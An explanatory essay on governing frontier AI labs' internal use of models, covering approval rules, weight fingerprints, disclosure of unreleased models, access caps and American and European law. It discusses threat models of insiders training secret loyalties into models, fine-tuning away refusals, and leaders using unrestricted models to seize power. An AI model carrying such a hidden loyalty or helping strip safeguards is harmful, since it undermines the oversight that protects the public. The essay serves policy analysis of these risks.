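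Suppose a company requires approval from its heads of security, safety and research. All three report to the chief executive, who could promote or dismiss them. Replacing one of them with a board member or an outside auditor would make the rule much stronger, even though the number of approvals stays the same.

Fine-tuning is harder to control because researchers routinely retrain models, and almost any run could remove the safeguards from a copy. A company that closely supervised every run would slow its own safety research, which needs unrestricted models. It could closely supervise only large runs, but a small run may be enough to remove refusals.

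A digital fingerprint would let the company detect changes to the model's weights. The company calculates a short number from the file of weights just after training and stores it in several places. If anyone later changes the file, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored number. The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that someone trained into the model before the company calculated it, so the paper also proposes dividing development between teams and having several people review the code. A separate team would then try to break through all these defences, posing as an insider who wants an unrestricted model.

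### Disclosing unreleased models

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun voluntarily disclosing some unreleased models. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph on 22 November that ended with an internal model from that month. On 4 December, Anthropic published data on three internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, on a measure of overall ability.

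Outsiders could therefore see, as it happened, that Anthropic's staff were ahead of the public. The graphs are less helpful for judging what that lead made possible. Both plot pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code, among other things. A company could make a model much better at hacking during that stage without changing its published loss.

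More useful disclosures would cover who uses an internal model, what they use it for, and how much computing power they use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers part of this, with figures on how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

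Companies will want to withhold some information because disclosure gives rivals hints and shows thieves what is worth stealing. When METR examined Anthropic, it accepted redactions but kept the right to say that Anthropic had made them and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but they know roughly how much of it there is. A legislature could require at least this much disclosure about redactions in every outside review, and give a few of its members from each party the full text.

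### Limiting how long insiders can wait

A cap on the calendar lag would set a maximum time between a model's first use by staff and its release to others. Anthropic would have met a 90-day cap with Mythos Preview if release to partners counted, since they officially got the model after 42 days, but not if only release to the general public counted, since Fable 5 came out after 105 days.

A time limit on exclusive access that ends only with public release could force a company to publish a dangerous hacking model before anyone had repaired their software. If sharing with partners were enough, a company could comply by giving the model to three friendly companies. A better version might keep the time limit running until bodies with a reason to check the developer, such as an opposition party's technical staff and an independent auditor, can use the model too.

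Companies could avoid a 90-day cap by replacing the model on day 89, which would restart the count. Counting from the first internal use of any model above a set level of ability would close that loophole, but someone would have to measure that level. Faster progress would also weaken the rule, because staff would get further ahead of the public in 90 days. A cap of several weeks would also not help in a constitutional crisis that lasted three days.

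Pachocki has proposed limiting how capable AI models can become. Kaplan describes "common limits" that each company would adopt and not cross until it could monitor its AI well enough. If the limits applied to internal models, the leading company would have to stop at the same point as the others, which could then catch up. But companies would set and enforce the limits themselves, so the proposal relies on the leading company to give up its advantage voluntarily.

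### Fairer lists and more suppliers

Published criteria would make it harder for a company or an official to trade access for favours. The rules would state what an applicant must show, require reasons for each refusal and allow an appeal to someone who did not make the decision. Anthropic's October rules for security professionals include the first of these provisions. The American government's framework, which remained secret, offered outsiders none of them.

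Criteria alone may not expose improper refusals, because "trustworthy" can mean almost anything. An official could, for example, reject a broadcaster by citing concerns he can't discuss. An inspector would need a record of every refusal, across all developers, to notice that companies that criticise the president wait longer than similar companies that don't. Keeping such a record costs little. The main risk is that applicants, including hostile ones, learn what evidence to fake, so officials would still have to check it.

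Davidson and colleagues propose that several companies supply military AI, so that no single company becomes indispensable. If an army uses one developer's model for everything, that developer can demand favours, and a secret loyalty in the model would affect every unit. They would also look at which AI the suppliers themselves use, because three drone makers that all used the same developer's AI to design their drones would still give that developer a way into all of them.

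This proposal would require extra contracts and security checks, and having more suppliers would also let the state easily replace one that refuses. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the government cut off Anthropic. Competition protects the government from a company, but it can also make it easier for the government to avoid a company's limits. To prevent that, the limits would have to be in law or in every supplier's contract.

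### What the law requires

The most explicit American rules on internal use are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, in the form set by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

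Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Their main duties apply to developers whose yearly revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish a policy that covers the risks of internal use and send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of those risks.

| | California | New York |
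|---|---|---|
| Timing of the summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or another schedule the state accepts |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with the names of major owners |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle serious safety risks | No provision in the act |
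| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Even the largest Californian penalty is only 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company these duties cover.

Neither law specifically addresses seizing power. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct, such as help with a biological weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An executive who personally directed a model to break into a political party's servers would therefore fall outside the definition, although the break-in would still violate ordinary hacking laws. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly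 conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

The computing threshold may miss some strong models too. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these were among the most capable models of their time. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that Mythos and Fable could be above the threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish thinks this could cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors'.

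California's whistleblower protection is broader in one respect, because it covers a frontier developer's models of any size. Staff who assess serious safety risks can report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel and share its reports with their officers and directors every quarter, though a report need not go to an officer or director accused in it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

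An engineer who notices a strange request from the chief executive may not count as someone who assesses safety risks. California's general whistleblower law could still protect her if she reports a crime, but a plan to manipulate a legislature might not be one. Davidson and colleagues treat whistleblowers as a last resort for when other kinds of openness fail. Whistleblowers also become scarcer as AI replaces the staff who might have noticed misconduct.

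### The European rules

The EU's AI Act may apply to internal use through more general wording. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined the act as it stood in January 2026, together with the code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance. The act covers AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU "for own use". It exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a model that speeds up commercial product development should not qualify for this exemption.

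The code requires signatories to manage serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release it. But they don't have to submit the detailed report on a model's abilities until they place the model on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures. One of the act's explanatory notes suggests that building a model into a working system can count as placing it on the market, which might extend the detailed reporting requirement to internal models. However, Kwon and Casper consider the act's key boundaries untested.

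### A model that changes between reports

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the American and European rules. The rules don't make clear which internal uses they cover, models change too often for assessments to stay current, and regulators can't easily learn which models exist. The state laws, for example, mention "extensive" internal use without defining it. New York's register will list the large developers but not the models they run. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code and weights, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

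Their example of the second gap is a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains daily. Suppose it can exploit 30% of the flaws in a test set at the start. Over the next 40 working days, each round of training adds half a percentage point. The company's policy treats a change as important if it adds at least 5 points. No single change comes close, but by March the model succeeds on

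30 + 40 × 0.5 = 50%

of the flaws. Measuring each version against the last one assessed, instead of against the previous day's, would trigger a review after ten rounds.

That correction would not be enough in California. Under SB 53, a company must publish a report on a "substantially modified" model when it makes the model available to outsiders. For a model that the company keeps internal, the state would normally get only a quarterly summary of whatever assessments the company has made. If the company made no new assessment after January, the summary could be accurate and still leave out the improvement.

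Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as performing work the company relies on or accessing sensitive systems. This test would fit internal use better than the word "extensive", but regulators would depend on the company's own description of what the model does. A limit based on how much computing power the model uses would be easier to check, though it would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Kwon and Casper also suggest penalties linked to revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models.

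Congress could override the state rules before anyone improves them. A House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that a Senate draft would also override state laws, while creating a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. That power could stop a reckless developer, but without published criteria and appeals, it would also strengthen the officials who already decide who gets access.

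### Objections to sharing and supervision

Developers can object that inspectors would see secrets worth billions of dollars. Other industries have dealt with a similar problem. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and that drug companies give regulators detailed trial plans and results before selling a drug. The comparison is imperfect because someone can memorize a training method and take it elsewhere. Still, it supports letting a few well-vetted inspectors see the details and publishing only their conclusions.

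Developers also complain that approvals and logs slow down work. Davidson and colleagues accept this, and add that a power-seeking executive can more easily argue for removing a burdensome safeguard. It makes sense to concentrate these requirements on unrestricted models and very large projects, where an extra day's wait for a second signature is a small burden compared with the possible harm.

Security officials worry that every parliament, court or auditor with a strong model gives foreign spies another target. Letting these bodies use a model on the developer's servers, without holding the weights, reduces the damage from a break-in but doesn't prevent one. The objection is strongest for weapons research and much weaker for political advice, where a leak would do less harm and exclusive use is most dangerous.

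Officials may also say they can't collect signatures during an attack. An emergency exception with a review a week later would usually meet that need. But a president who wanted to stay in power illegally would also declare an emergency, and could succeed before the review began. The exception should therefore be limited to uses against foreign attackers, and the legislature should receive a copy of the logs immediately.

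Supporters of open release can object that the circle of trusted institutions is still small and that powerful people choose its members. Publishing the weights avoids that choice. Davidson and colleagues largely agree when it comes to strategy and most everyday abilities, since they prefer public access wherever it is safe. But publishing a model that can write exploits or help with a biological weapon can't be undone if it turns out to be a mistake. Delaying publication while defenders repair their systems is reasonable, as long as the delay has an end date that someone outside the developer can enforce.

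A serious objection is that a leader determined to seize power would remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues admit that this could happen to many of them. A chief executive can quickly cancel an internal rule, but he can't recall logs that an auditor already has or take back a model that parliament runs on its own chips. A head of government could target the auditor and the chips as well, but he would have to do it openly, while officials and soldiers who might resist him were still deciding what to do.
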